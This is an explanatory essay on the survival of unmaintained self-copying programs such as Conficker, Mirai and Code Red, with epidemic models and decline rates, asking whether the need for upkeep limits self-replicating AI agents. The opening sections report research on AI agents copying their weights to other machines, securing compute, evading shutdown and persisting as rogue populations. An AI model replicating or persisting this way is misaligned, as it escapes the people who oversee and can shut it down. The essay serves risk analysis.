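# How long autonomous programs survive without maintenance, and whether upkeep limits self-replicating AI agents

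## What it means for a program to survive without a maintainer

Computer programs need upkeep. Somebody has to pay for the machines they run on, renew the internet addresses and accounts they use, and repair the code when the systems around it change. When that work stops, many programs soon stop running, but others continue. Conficker, a worm that first appeared in 2008, kept infecting Windows machines long after its creators stopped updating it.

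AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands and use tools over many steps, have renewed interest in such cases. Researchers are testing whether these agents can copy themselves to other machines without permission. If programs stop working when nobody maintains them, the need for upkeep may also limit agents that spread this way, although an agent that writes code might avoid that limit by doing part of the upkeep itself.

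Judgements about how close this is have changed quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, stated that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible and that AI systems had resisted shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. By October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) had reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones could replicate end to end in simplified tests. They thought that models small enough for smart ovens and Android TV boxes might be months from doing the same. Most of the evidence on how long such copies would last without maintenance comes from older and much simpler programs.

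### Worms, botnets and self-copying agents

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Each machine running a copy is a host. A botnet is a set of infected hosts that take orders from one operator. It may recruit hosts as a worm does, but Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2006), in *A Multifaceted Approach to Understanding the Botnet Phenomenon*, treat the command channel as its defining feature. The control server is the machine or address from which the hosts fetch their instructions over that channel.

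A takedown is a coordinated legal or technical action that cuts a botnet off from its operator. It often involves a sinkhole, a server where defenders receive the traffic that infected hosts would otherwise send to their control server. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues explain in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* that a sinkhole also shows defenders every address that tries to connect, so they can use it to measure the botnet.

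An AI agent that copies itself has to transfer more than a worm does, including its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts self-replication as complete only when the agent has put its weights, its application code and a working software environment onto another machine without human supervision. Rogue replication is the spread of such agents outside anyone's control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes them copying themselves, securing computing power, evading shutdown and forming a population that outlives its original task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats persistence as a separate ability from obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines and finding the resources to run them.

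### Four things that can survive

"Survive" can refer to one running process, the infection of one host, the whole population of copies, or the program's ability to do anything useful. A process may last minutes, while a host may stay infected through many restarts if the program starts again each time. The population may persist even as every original host drops out of it.

Mirai, a botnet of household devices such as cameras and routers, persisted because new infections replaced the ones that ended. Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, cite earlier findings that most Mirai infections last a few hours and that some variants crash often. In the networks they could measure well, they estimate that about 2,980 hosts carried Mirai on an average day in February 2018, and that about 8,650 different hosts carried it at some point over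 28 days.

A population of programs can also keep spreading after it has stopped serving its purpose. Abu Rajab and colleagues captured 192 bots, the programs that run on a botnet's infected machines, all of which took orders through the chat system IRC. Thirty-four of them started looking for new machines to infect as soon as they had infected one, without waiting for a command. These 34 kept spreading even though every control server or channel they tried to join was out of reach, either because the chat service had banned the channel or because the address no longer led anywhere. An earlier study that Abu Rajab and colleagues cite had found botnets of this type with up to 350,000 infected machines.

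Suppose that a worm sends advertising email from 10,000 machines and fetches the text of every message from a single control server. In March its author stops paying for the server's address, and the copies stop sending email. Owners clean or replace infected machines at a clean-up rate of 5 per cent a month. If the worm can no longer spread, the number of infected machines halves about every thirteen and a half months, and about 460 are still infected five years later. If it can spread, and infects as many machines each month as owners clean or replace, the number stays at 10,000. Whether the worm survived past March depends on whether survival means remaining on machines or still sending email.

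*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes the same balance for AI agents, stating that persistence becomes practical when new copies appear faster than anyone takes them down. This condition concerns only the survival of the population. The paper reserves its highest level of autonomy for agents that can also fund themselves and revise their own code as circumstances change, which is closer to survival of function.

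### Unattended, abandoned and maintained programs

Somebody may still be paying for a program that nobody watches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that an organisation believes it has decommissioned but that keep running, using resources and taking actions for which it remains answerable. Such an agent lasts as long as somebody pays for it, so it could stop when a card expires or an accountant queries the bill.

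Abandoned programs have no such backer. The 34 bots with unreachable control servers ran on electricity and internet connections that the owners of the infected machines unknowingly supplied. The bots kept spreading without anyone having to renew anything, but nobody could direct them.

Well-known botnets tend to be actively maintained. The operators of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details, registered a new address for it every week, and companion software on each infected machine checked for updates every two hours. Hajime, a botnet of household devices, received several updates between January and May 2018, so Böck and colleagues had to choose a 28-day period without updates to count it. The IRC operators in the 2006 study stayed in their channels longer than any other users. They watched their bots, moved them to new servers and sent them replacement software.

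The age of a botnet like these mostly reflects how long its operators kept working, so it is weak evidence of what the code would have done alone. Torpig may show what happens when that work lapses. Its operators had not registered all of the weekly addresses in advance, which let Stone-Gross and colleagues control the botnet for ten days in early 2009.

Whether a self-replicating AI has a human maintainer depends partly on how its spread begins. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. Someone who releases an AI worm may continue to maintain it, as botnet operators do. An agent that spreads on its own initiative has no human maintainer from the start and would have to maintain itself.

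### Why addresses are a poor count of machines

To measure how fast a population of infected machines shrinks, researchers have to count it repeatedly, and they can usually count only internet addresses. Providers reassign addresses among customers, so one machine can appear many times. The Torpig botnet allowed a direct check because each infected machine reported an identifier that depended mainly on its hard disk. In ten days, Stone-Gross and colleagues saw 1,247,642 addresses, which belonged to about 182,800 machines. One machine used 694 of them. The error also varied by country. Germany had fewer than half as many infected machines as the United States but twice as many addresses.

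The most serious problem with counting IP addresses to measure survival is that it distorts trends. More than three quarters of the Torpig machines appeared in the first 48 hours and few new ones appeared after that, but the cumulative count of addresses kept rising at a steady rate. Such a count can make a botnet look as if it is growing when its size is stable or shrinking.

Böck and colleagues measured how far address counts overstate the number of machines by using devices whose true number they knew, the small probes that volunteers host for an internet measurement project called RIPE Atlas. Counting addresses gave 1.14 times the true number over one day, 2.06 times over seven days and 5.12 times over 28. Their correction uses the time d that a provider leaves an address with one customer. Over an observation of length T, a machine that is always online will show (T + d)/d addresses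 on average, since the observation usually begins and ends partway through an assignment. If addresses change daily, a week of observation gives eight addresses per machine. The method makes this calculation separately for each network because d varies so much between providers.

Shared addresses cause the opposite error, an undercount. A home router puts all the machines behind it on one public address, and some providers do the same with groups of customers. Among the Torpig machines on private networks, 9,336 shared 2,753 addresses, so a count of addresses would have missed more than two thirds of them. Böck and colleagues know of no general way to detect this.

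Another common method takes the peak number of addresses active at once. It avoids most double counting but misses machines that come and go. For the same 28 days of Mirai, counting every address gave 37,389, the corrected estimate was 8,654, and the peak was 2,335. Nobody knows the true figure, and half-lives calculated from these different series may differ.

Counts of infected machines can include some that belong to researchers and other outsiders. Stone-Gross and colleagues subtracted 114 apparent researchers and other curious visitors from their Torpig total, which hardly changed it. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, a study of the Storm botnet, had to separate active bots from researchers and from outsiders who were deliberately polluting the network. In a botnet that has nearly died out, such visitors could make up a good part of the remaining count.

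### Which lifetimes get recorded

Abu Rajab and colleagues report that the botnets that shut down during their study had been active for about 47 days on average. The average lifetime of the whole group is almost certainly longer, because the study lasted little more than three months and 84 per cent of the control servers were still up when it ended. The size of the difference cannot be calculated from the study. However, only 55 per cent of the surviving servers still had bots scanning for victims.

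A temporary outage can also look like a program's permanent end. One botnet in the study lost its control server from 12 to 30 April 2006, and if the study had ended on 20 April, the researchers would have counted the botnet as dead. Soon after the server came back, the botnet was growing much faster and had reinfected the researchers' decoy machines.

Programs that stop running early leave less evidence. The researchers concentrated on long-lived botnets and left the 34 self-spreading bots out of their worldwide survey of addresses because the control servers were unavailable. That was sensible for a study of how operators run botnets, but it excluded the abandoned programs, which matter most here. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files in 2017, is a well-documented example of a program that was stopped early. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026)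 reports that an accidental kill switch halted the attack after seven hours. People remember WannaCry because of the damage, which the paper estimates at about $1 billion. A worm that crashed within hours and harmed nobody would probably have gone unrecorded. The famous survivors therefore show that a program can last for years without maintenance, but we can't tell from them how many others failed.

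### What ends a program

The causes of death fall into five groups, and most of them leave something running.

| Cause | What happens | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned or replaced hosts | Owners repair, reset or discard infected machines | The population, if new infections keep pace |
| Changed surroundings | Unchanged code stops working with newer systems and services, a failure known as software rot | Copies on machines that nobody has updated |
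| Lost control servers | An address lapses or a server closes, and instructions stop | Spreading, if the code needs no orders for it |
| Deliberate disruption | Defenders cut off the operator or trigger a kill switch | Infections that nobody has cleaned |
| Exhausted money or computing power | Accounts close, or the available machines cannot run the program | Copies on capable machines that someone else pays for |

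An ordinary worm seldom runs short of money or computing power, because it is small and its victims pay for the computers it runs on. These limits matter more for a large language model. Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. One of them did not think a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could feasibly replicate itself at present, given the resources it needs.

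Smaller models ease that constraint. In tests by Zhou and Freeman, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They expect replication to be slower, however, with a population on cheap devices taking days to double. Mirai typically held a device for a few hours. An agent that needed days to make each copy would have to keep its hosts far longer than Mirai did, or it would lose them before replacing itself.

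## Worms that kept spreading after their authors left

Epidemiologists use equations to describe the balance between new infections and recoveries in human diseases. In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied these equations to computer viruses, which then spread mostly on floppy disks. Their model gives the condition under which an unmaintained program persists, and a half-life for one that does not. The best measurements to compare with the model come from the Conficker worm, because defenders kept counting its infections for more than five years after its operators last updated it in April 2009.

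### The balance between infection and clean-up

Suppose that N machines are vulnerable to a worm and that I of them have it. Early on, when almost every machine the worm reaches is still clean, each infected machine infects b others a week. Owners clean infected machines at a rate of d a week, and a cleaned machine can catch the worm again. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach machines that already have it, and only a fraction 1 − I/N of them cause a new infection. The weekly change in the number of infected machines is therefore

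bI(1 − I/N) − dI

This is the Kephart–White equation. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, gives it with b split into an infection rate per connection and the average number of connections per machine.

If b is smaller than d, the number of infected machines falls from the start and the worm dies out. If b is larger, the number grows until new infections and clean-ups balance, at I = N(1 − d/b). With b five times d, 80 per cent of the vulnerable machines end up infected. The point where b equals d is the epidemic threshold. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, simulated both cases with 100 machines. The infection rose and levelled off when b was five times d, but reached a few machines and disappeared when b was 10 per cent below d.

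An author's upkeep can change only b and d in the equation. The author can raise b by adding new ways for the worm to spread, or lower d by making it harder to remove. After the author leaves, both rates stay the same until the machines or their owners change.

When b is below d and the worm is rare among the vulnerable machines, I/N is close to zero. The number of infected machines then shrinks at the constant rate d − b, so its half-life is ln 2/(d − b), or about 0.69/(d − b). If owners clean infected machines at a rate of 0.04 a week and the worm no longer spreads, the half-life is 17 weeks. If each infected machine still infects others at a rate of 0.03 a week, the half-life is 69 weeks with the same cleaning rate.

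A single large clean-up makes little lasting difference in this model, because it reduces I without changing b or d. An approximate test came in March 1992, when news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would overwrite hard disks on the 6th. People bought so much anti-virus software that some shops sold out, and they found viruses of every kind. Stoned, the most common virus at the time, turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. White and colleagues recorded fewer incidents over the next few months than before the scare, but the number then rose again, although not for every type of virus.

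Most viruses of that period never established themselves. The IBM group followed several hundred thousand office computers for six years and saw fewer than 10 per cent of the thousands of known viruses in a real incident. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, attribute this partly to viruses that were below the epidemic threshold. Long-lived programs like Conficker are therefore rare among self-copying programs.

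### Why weak viruses lingered

The viruses that persisted in the 1990s fitted the model badly. They circulated for years while infecting only a tiny fraction of computers. In the model, a steady level that low requires b to be barely above d, and it would be a strange coincidence if every persistent virus had such closely matched rates. In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* traced the problem to the model's assumption that all machines have about the same number of connections.

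In many real networks, most machines have few connections and a small number have very many. The well-connected machines catch a virus often and pass it to many others, so they can keep it going even if a typical machine is cleaned before it infects another. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model of such a network, the share of machines infected in the steady state is approximately 2e^(−1/(mλ)), where λ is the infection rate along one connection divided by the clean-up rate, and m is the smallest number of connections any machine has. As λ falls, the share becomes extremely small but does not reach zero.

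In an unevenly connected network where machines have at least three connections and six on average, an average machine infected by a virus with λ = 0.05 passes on 0.3 infections before its owner cleans it. If every machine had about six connections, the virus would die out, because the threshold for λ would be one sixth, or 0.167. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found a threshold of 0.164 when they simulated an even network of this kind in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*. On the uneven network, the same virus persists on about one in 400 machines.

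The result is exact only for an infinitely large network. Chakrabarti and colleagues derived a threshold for networks of any shape, which depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines are connected. In a large uneven network, this threshold is very low but not zero. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, add that every infection in a finite network ends eventually, because at some point all the machines will happen to be clean at once and nothing will be left to restart it. Above the threshold, however, this can take so long that the infection is permanent for practical purposes.

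Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also measured how long real viruses lasted, using reports of 814 viruses collected by the trade publication *Virus Bulletin* between February 1996 and March 2000. They calculated the fraction still circulating at each age. Many viruses disappeared within two months. After that, the fraction fell exponentially. Its characteristic lifetime, the time it takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value, was about 14 months for viruses that infected documents or the start-up sector of disks, and six to nine months for those that infected program files. The corresponding half-lives are about ten months and four to six months.

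Anti-virus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks of the first report, so the viruses survived long after people could have removed them. The measured lifetimes may be too short, because the calculation leaves out viruses still circulating when the data ended.

Uneven connections probably mattered less for the worms that came later. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani were considering viruses that spread between people who exchange email or disks. A worm that tries internet addresses at random can reach a machine even if its owner has no contact with the infected machine's owner. This is closer to the even mixing in the original equation.

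### Conficker's outbreak and the end of its upkeep

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) dates the first detection of the Conficker worm to November 2008. The worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before, but in January 2009 a third of machines still lacked the patch. On 29 December 2008, Conficker's authors released a second version that could also spread on USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker disabled Windows updates and popular anti-virus products and blocked access to security websites, which slowed the clean-up.

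Every day each infected machine tried to contact 250 newly generated internet addresses. The operators could send new instructions by registering any one of these, so defenders had to block them all. In late January 2009 Microsoft, anti-virus companies, academic researchers and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, formed the Conficker Working Group to block them. The group made small errors on two occasions in March, which allowed the operators to update part of the botnet. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines.

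On 9 April 2009 Conficker's operators used the botnet to install a program that sold fake anti-virus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it. That was the botnet's last significant use. About a year later, a Symantec executive said in eWeek's *Conficker* that it had not really been active since. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake anti-virus business, but Microsoft's $250,000 reward for finding the worm's creator had apparently still not been paid in 2015, according to Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*.

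Nobody knows for certain why the operators gave up. The Working Group's review, which Chapman (2011) summarised in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*, suggests that the publicity may have frightened them or that they were waiting for someone to rent the botnet. The review counts the blocking of the addresses as a success and the clean-up as the group's biggest failure, since more than five million computers still had the worm.

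Conficker continued to grow without its operators. In the typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, some twenty months after the last update. Asghari and colleagues looked for an event that could have started the decline and found none. The patches were nearly two years old by then, and the arrests came later. Their explanation is that the worm had infected almost every machine it could. In the simple model, infections would then have stayed at that level, but they fell, presumably because owners were patching and replacing vulnerable machines, which reduced N, the number of machines the worm could infect.

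### How fast Conficker declined

The Working Group pointed the addresses it had taken over at sinkholes, and Asghari and colleagues obtained the records for February 2009 to September 2014. Few later studies of abandoned programs have records this long, since most sinkhole data cover weeks. The record is also easier to interpret because no one was operating Conficker. In an active botnet, a change in numbers may reflect a new attack, a new defence or both, but after 2009 the Conficker figures mainly reflected what owners did with their machines.

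The raw counts were of little use on their own. eWeek gave the Working Group's count for 28 October 2009 as more than seven million addresses, while Symantec reported nearly 6.5 million computers. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) reported 24.9 million addresses in the first eight days of January 2010. Reassigned addresses account for much of the difference.

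Asghari and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring how fast the botnet shrank without first working out how many machines it contained. They counted the different addresses that appeared in each hour and took the average. Few machines change address within an hour, so Germany's count was not inflated relative to that of the Netherlands, even though addresses typically changed every day in Germany and Dutch customers could keep one for months. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off or make no contact in that hour, but as long as it misses about the same share each week, it falls at the same rate as the botnet.

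The researchers then removed false drops in the counts, which appeared when sinkholes failed, sometimes for hours and once for several weeks. They compared each weekly value with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% of values furthest from it. They excluded India, where providers put many customers behind one IP address, and Malaysia, where the disruptions lasted for months. For the remaining 62 countries, they divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers and fitted a curve in two parts, with S-shaped growth up to the peak and a constant percentage decline after it. The curve fitted every country closely, with an R² of at least 0.95.

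In the median country, the number of infected machines fell exponentially from its peak at a rate of 0.009 a week. After a year it was about 63 per cent of the peak (e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 0.63), and it halved in about 77 weeks (ln 2/0.009).

| Countries | Net decline per week | Decline per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | about 0.005 | 23% | about 139 weeks |
| Median | 0.009 | 37% | 77 weeks |
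| Fast | above 0.013 | more than 50% | less than 52 weeks |

Asghari and colleagues estimate that nearly a million machines were still infected when the data ended in September 2014. This roughly agrees with the median rate of decline. If infections fell by 0.9 per cent a week from the end of 2010, 17 per cent would remain after about 195 weeks, in September 2014. If one million was 17 per cent, the peak was just under six million, which is within the range of estimates from 2009 and 2010.

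The 0.009 figure is a net rate, because Conficker was still infecting machines during its decline, including some that owners had already cleaned. Reinfection was a serious problem for some companies, and two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers had the worm again soon after removing it. Owners must therefore have cleaned or replaced machines faster than the net figure suggests. For example, if each infected machine caused 0.01 new infections a week, owners were removing the worm at a rate of 0.019 a week, and a typical infection lasted about half as long as the 77 weeks would imply. The sinkhole data cannot separate the two rates, but the population's survival depends on the net rate.

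### Differences between countries

At the worm's peak, the number of infections in each country ranged from 0.01 per cent to just over 1 per cent of the number of broadband subscribers. Part of this variation came from differences in the share of computers that ran Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable systems. After Asghari and colleagues adjusted for that share, countries' level of development in information technology and rate of software piracy accounted for 78 per cent of the remaining variation. Countries with a low level of development in information technology had 2.2 times as many infections per vulnerable user as those with a high level, and countries with high piracy rates had 5.5 times as many as those with low rates.

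These are correlations between countries, but the effect of piracy has a plausible explanation. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their software. Their machines then receive neither the patch against Conficker nor the removal tool that Microsoft distributes with its updates.

Governments and industry bodies in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had set up national programmes to speed up the clean-up. The programmes helped internet providers notify customers with infected machines and helped those customers remove the infection. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of infections. When they compared rates of decline in countries with and without a programme, the p-value was 0.54, so a difference as large as the one they saw could easily have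 arisen by chance.

So few countries had programmes that the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely. The researchers also checked whether the programmes had targeted the wrong networks, but most of the infected machines belonged to customers of ordinary internet providers. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on to providers. The providers may have done little with it because the botnet no longer had an operator and seemed harmless, in which case Conficker survived longer partly because its operators had left.

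Asghari and colleagues think the providers were wrong to ignore Conficker. They compared its addresses with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, over six weeks in late 2014. About 15 per cent of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker data. Changing and shared addresses could inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 per cent, far more than two small, unrelated groups of machines would share. Machines infected with Conficker were evidently prone to other infections.

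The replacement of old computers did not explain the decline well either. In many countries, Conficker infections declined more slowly than the share of computers running Windows XP or Vista, so people with infected machines were slower than average to upgrade. A population of infected machines will become harder to clean over time if attentive owners clean or replace theirs first.

### Detections after 2014

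Later figures for Conficker come mostly from security companies, which count how often their software finds or blocks the worm on customers' machines. Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* gives 2,564,618 detections for 2012 and about 1.8 million for 2013. Dark Reading's *Conficker* reports that Trend Micro counted about 290,000 in 2015, about 300,000 in 2016 and about 330,000 for most of 2017.

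If the number of infected machines had fallen by 37 per cent a year, it would have dropped by about 61 per cent between 2015 and 2017, but detections rose slightly. Detections may not closely track the number of infected machines, because they also depend on how many customers a company has, and one infected machine can set off many alarms. Still, we would expect detections to level off if the remaining machines belonged to people who were never going to clean them.

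*After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die* gives the most recent count, from around 2020, when the security company Bitdefender was registering up to 150,000 detections a month, mainly in Brazil, India, Thailand and the Philippines. These detections show that the worm was still trying to spread eleven years after its last update. The figure is higher than Trend Micro's, but the two companies have different customers, so the difference does not mean that Conficker had recovered.

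### Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry

Conficker's long decline was unusual for an internet worm. White and colleagues observed in 1995 that internet worms had so far spread fast and then disappeared within hours or days, but warned that this might change. Two of the best-known worms of the following decade spread much faster than Conficker.

Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft software in July 2001. *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, by Serazzi and Zanero, explains that the worm followed a built-in calendar. On the 20th of each month, infected servers stopped spreading the worm and began to flood the White House website with traffic, and on the 1st of the next month they started spreading it again. Code Red had infected about 359,000 machines in some 14 hours when the first pause began. After it resumed on 1 August, it peaked at 275,000 machines.

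The built-in date only paused Code Red. Restarting a server removed the worm, which existed only in memory, but the server could catch it again unless somebody had installed the patch. Serazzi and Zanero think patching during the pause probably explains the lower second peak. At Conficker's median rate of decline, a drop that large would have taken about seven months. The two peaks are only a rough measure, but they suggest that the people running web servers responded much faster than the owners of Conficker's machines.

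SQL Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, spread even faster. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red, and the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines, although a patch had been available for about six months.

Spreading this fast has little effect on how long a worm lasts. When b is very large, d/b is close to zero, so the steady level N(1 − d/b) is almost N. The worm infects nearly every vulnerable machine it can reach, and after that its numbers depend on how many vulnerable machines stay online. A worm with a b ten times lower would take longer to reach the same point and then decline in much the same way.

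WannaCry shows that a worm can remain on machines after somebody has stopped the damage. Its kill switch was an internet domain that each copy tried to contact when it started. A copy that received an answer stopped there, but the infected machine still needed cleaning. Almost two years after the outbreak of May 2017, HKCERT (2019), Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre, found WannaCry on 989 addresses in the territory in one quarter, and Conficker on 565. HKCERT had been asking internet providers to help clear botnets since 2013, and WannaCry was among its targets.

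A switch of this type works only while somebody keeps the domain registered and responding. Containing Conficker also took continuing work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* reported in 2011 that the Conficker Working Group was still blocking the worm's addresses and intended to continue. Both worms stayed on their hosts without upkeep, but people had to maintain the measures that kept them harmless.

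### Hosts that nobody looked after

Conficker's code did help it at first. The second version spread faster than the first because it had more ways to spread, and the worm slowed the clean-up by interfering with updates and anti-virus products. Code Red, by contrast, spread slowly at first because a mistake in its random number generator made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. It spread faster once a corrected version appeared.

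Differences in how long the infections lasted, however, must come mainly from the machines and their owners, not from the quality of the code. Much the same versions of Conficker circulated everywhere, yet the worm declined by 23 per cent a year in some countries and by more than 50 per cent in others. Belarus had one of the higher peaks and the fastest decline.

The viruses of the early 1990s are a cleaner comparison because their code stayed the same while the machines around them changed. Brain, one of the first viruses for personal computers, infected floppy disks but not hard disks, so it faded when people stopped starting their computers from floppies. Stoned, which started out on 5.25-inch disks, could infect only disks in a computer's first drive. It declined as manufacturers switched that drive to the 3.5-inch format.

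Jerusalem, a virus that infected program files, was among the most common in 1990, but the IBM group saw it only five times in 1994. White and colleagues concluded that Windows 3.0 and 3.1 caused the decline. Windows often failed to start on a computer with a typical file virus in memory, so the owner had to repair the machine before doing any work. Viruses that infected the start-up sector of a disk usually let Windows run normally, so owners had no reason to look for them. White and colleagues decided that anti-virus software was not responsible for the decline, because even old anti-virus programs could detect all the common viruses, and some of those viruses were spreading more widely than before.

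In the model's terms, Windows sharply raised the clean-up rate d for file viruses but not for start-up viruses. In 1994 the IBM group predicted that the two types would continue to diverge. By the second quarter of 1995, start-up viruses accounted for nearly 90 per cent of incidents, up from about half a few years earlier.

Conficker persisted on machines whose owners were under no such pressure to act. Trend Micro describes the worm's typical victim in 2017 as an organisation that depended on outdated, unpatched systems, often in a developing country. Government, manufacturing and healthcare accounted for 41 per cent of the detections of its most common version that year. Organisations in these fields often put off upgrades because old applications may not run on newer systems and the work is slow and expensive. Other infected machines had been forgotten. In eWeek's *Venerable Conficker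 Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems*, a former IT administrator describes a law firm whose internet phone trouble was caused by Conficker on old Windows XP machines that shared a network with the conference rooms.

An abandoned worm therefore survives longest on machines that stay switched on and connected, that nobody updates, and that work well enough that nobody investigates. Because their owners neglect them, these machines change little, so the worm can keep running without upkeep from its author. Conficker could use such machines because it was small and needed only an old version of Windows. A program that needs new or powerful hardware, such as a large language model, would more often run on machines that somebody pays attention to. Without maintenance, such a program would probably have a shorter half-life than Conficker's year and a half.

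## Infections that vanish when a device restarts

Conficker could stay on a Windows computer for years because it started again whenever the computer did. Much of the malware for home routers, cameras and video recorders runs only in memory, as Code Red did, so a restart removes it. But the restart doesn't fix the weakness that let the malware in, and the device is often reinfected within hours or days. This kind of malware survives only while something keeps reinfecting devices. Mirai, the best-known example, relied for this partly on servers that an operator had to keep running.

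### How Mirai grew and shrank

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and made headlines that September, when its operators used it to flood websites with traffic. Infected devices contacted random internet addresses and tried to log in with common factory-set passwords. When a login worked, the infected device sent the login details to a report server, and a separate loader program then installed Mirai on the new device.

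Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed the outbreak from July 2016 to February 2017, mainly with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million addresses whose incoming traffic they recorded. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because a normally random number in each probe always matched the address it was sent to. The telescope received 116.2 billion such probes from 55.4 million addresses. Since providers reassign addresses, the researchers measured the botnet's size by counting the hosts that were scanning at the start of each hour.

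The study used other sources for what the telescope could not show. Decoy devices and a public malware archive supplied 1,028 samples of Mirai. Internet-wide scans helped identify the types of device, and records of address look-ups helped tell one operator's botnet from another's. A program that posed as an infected device logged the operators' attack commands.

Mirai infected 834 devices in its first minute and about 64,500 in its first 20 hours, doubling roughly every 75 minutes. It then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. In late November, a variant began exploiting a flaw in certain home routers, and the total rose briefly to 600,000. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon afterwards. The total fell more slowly than expected after the patching, possibly because the patch took effect only when a router restarted. By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 devices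 were infected.

Internet providers probably caused much of the longer decline. Between 21 September and 28 February, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5 per cent at Telefónica Colombia, 90.2 per cent at the Vietnamese provider VNPT and 80.2 per cent at Claro. These three networks accounted for about 30 per cent of the total fall. Thousands of customers are unlikely to have secured their devices independently within five months, so Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the providers acted. If so, they achieved far more than the national clean-up programmes did against Conficker. A provider can filter traffic or change the settings of routers it has supplied without waiting for customers to act.

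### How long one infection lasts

Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, measured how long each Mirai infection lasted, which an hourly count of the botnet's size does not show. Each time Mirai starts on a device, it generates some random values and uses them in every probe until the infection ends. Its random number generator is so predictable that Griffioen could calculate from a few probes when the program had started. The infection was over when probes with those values stopped arriving. The data came from about 65,000 unused addresses between January and March 2018, and for six weeks 7,500 decoy devices also recorded which strain each attacker carried.

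Routers stayed infected for 12 hours on average. The standard deviation was 89 hours, so a few infections must have lasted days or weeks while most ended in well under 12 hours.

About 27,200 infections began each day and about 26,800 ended. Griffioen calculated that each infection led to 1.0033 new ones, and considered this surprisingly low for a program that scanned so aggressively. But the figure is close to one whenever the number of infected devices is stable, whether the malware spreads poorly or has already reached nearly every device it can infect. The second explanation fits better here, because 88.5 per cent of new infections were on devices that had been infected before.

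Mirai had also shrunk more than the published totals suggest. Griffioen recorded 203,920 infected hosts and compared this total with the 200,000 to 300,000 infected in 2016. But the 2016 figure counted devices active at the same time, while Griffioen's counted every host that appeared over several weeks. If 27,200 infections began each day and lasted half a day on average, only about 13,600 devices were infected at any moment. The 12-hour average is for routers, so the true number could differ, but Böck and colleagues also found only a few thousand Mirai hosts on an average day in February 2018.

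After an infection ended, the next one arrived 33 hours later on average, but only an hour and a half later when the same strain returned. Infected devices reported each working login they found to Mirai's operators, who could then go straight back to a device instead of waiting for a random probe to find it again. Griffioen suspects that some operators also watched for devices that had dropped out, but could not confirm this from outside.

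When infections are this short, the length of the gap between them matters a great deal. A router that is repeatedly infected for 12 hours and then clean for an hour and a half carries the malware 89 per cent of the time. If the clean period lasts 33 hours, the figure falls to 27 per cent.

An abandoned botnet of the original Mirai design would do much worse than that. Its devices would keep probing for victims, but once the report server or the loader had closed, nothing would install Mirai on the victims they found. If infections ended at a constant rate with an average length of 12 hours, the population would halve about every eight hours. Of 100,000 infected devices, about 250 would remain after three days. The few long infections would slow the decline, but the half-life would still be far shorter than Conficker's 77 weeks.

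### Rival strains on the same devices

Mirai's author published its source code on 30 September 2016, and other people were soon running their own versions, which competed for the same devices. When Mirai infects a device, it shuts down rival malware and closes the services through which another strain might enter. The first strain to infect a device therefore usually keeps it until the device restarts, when every strain has another chance.

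Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers, with no infrastructure shared between groups. Judging by address look-ups at one American provider, the botnet behind the first large attacks was the biggest in late September and early October, but newer ones overtook it by the middle of October. Some operators attacked each other. Of the 484 control-server addresses that issued attack commands, 47 were also targets of Mirai attacks.

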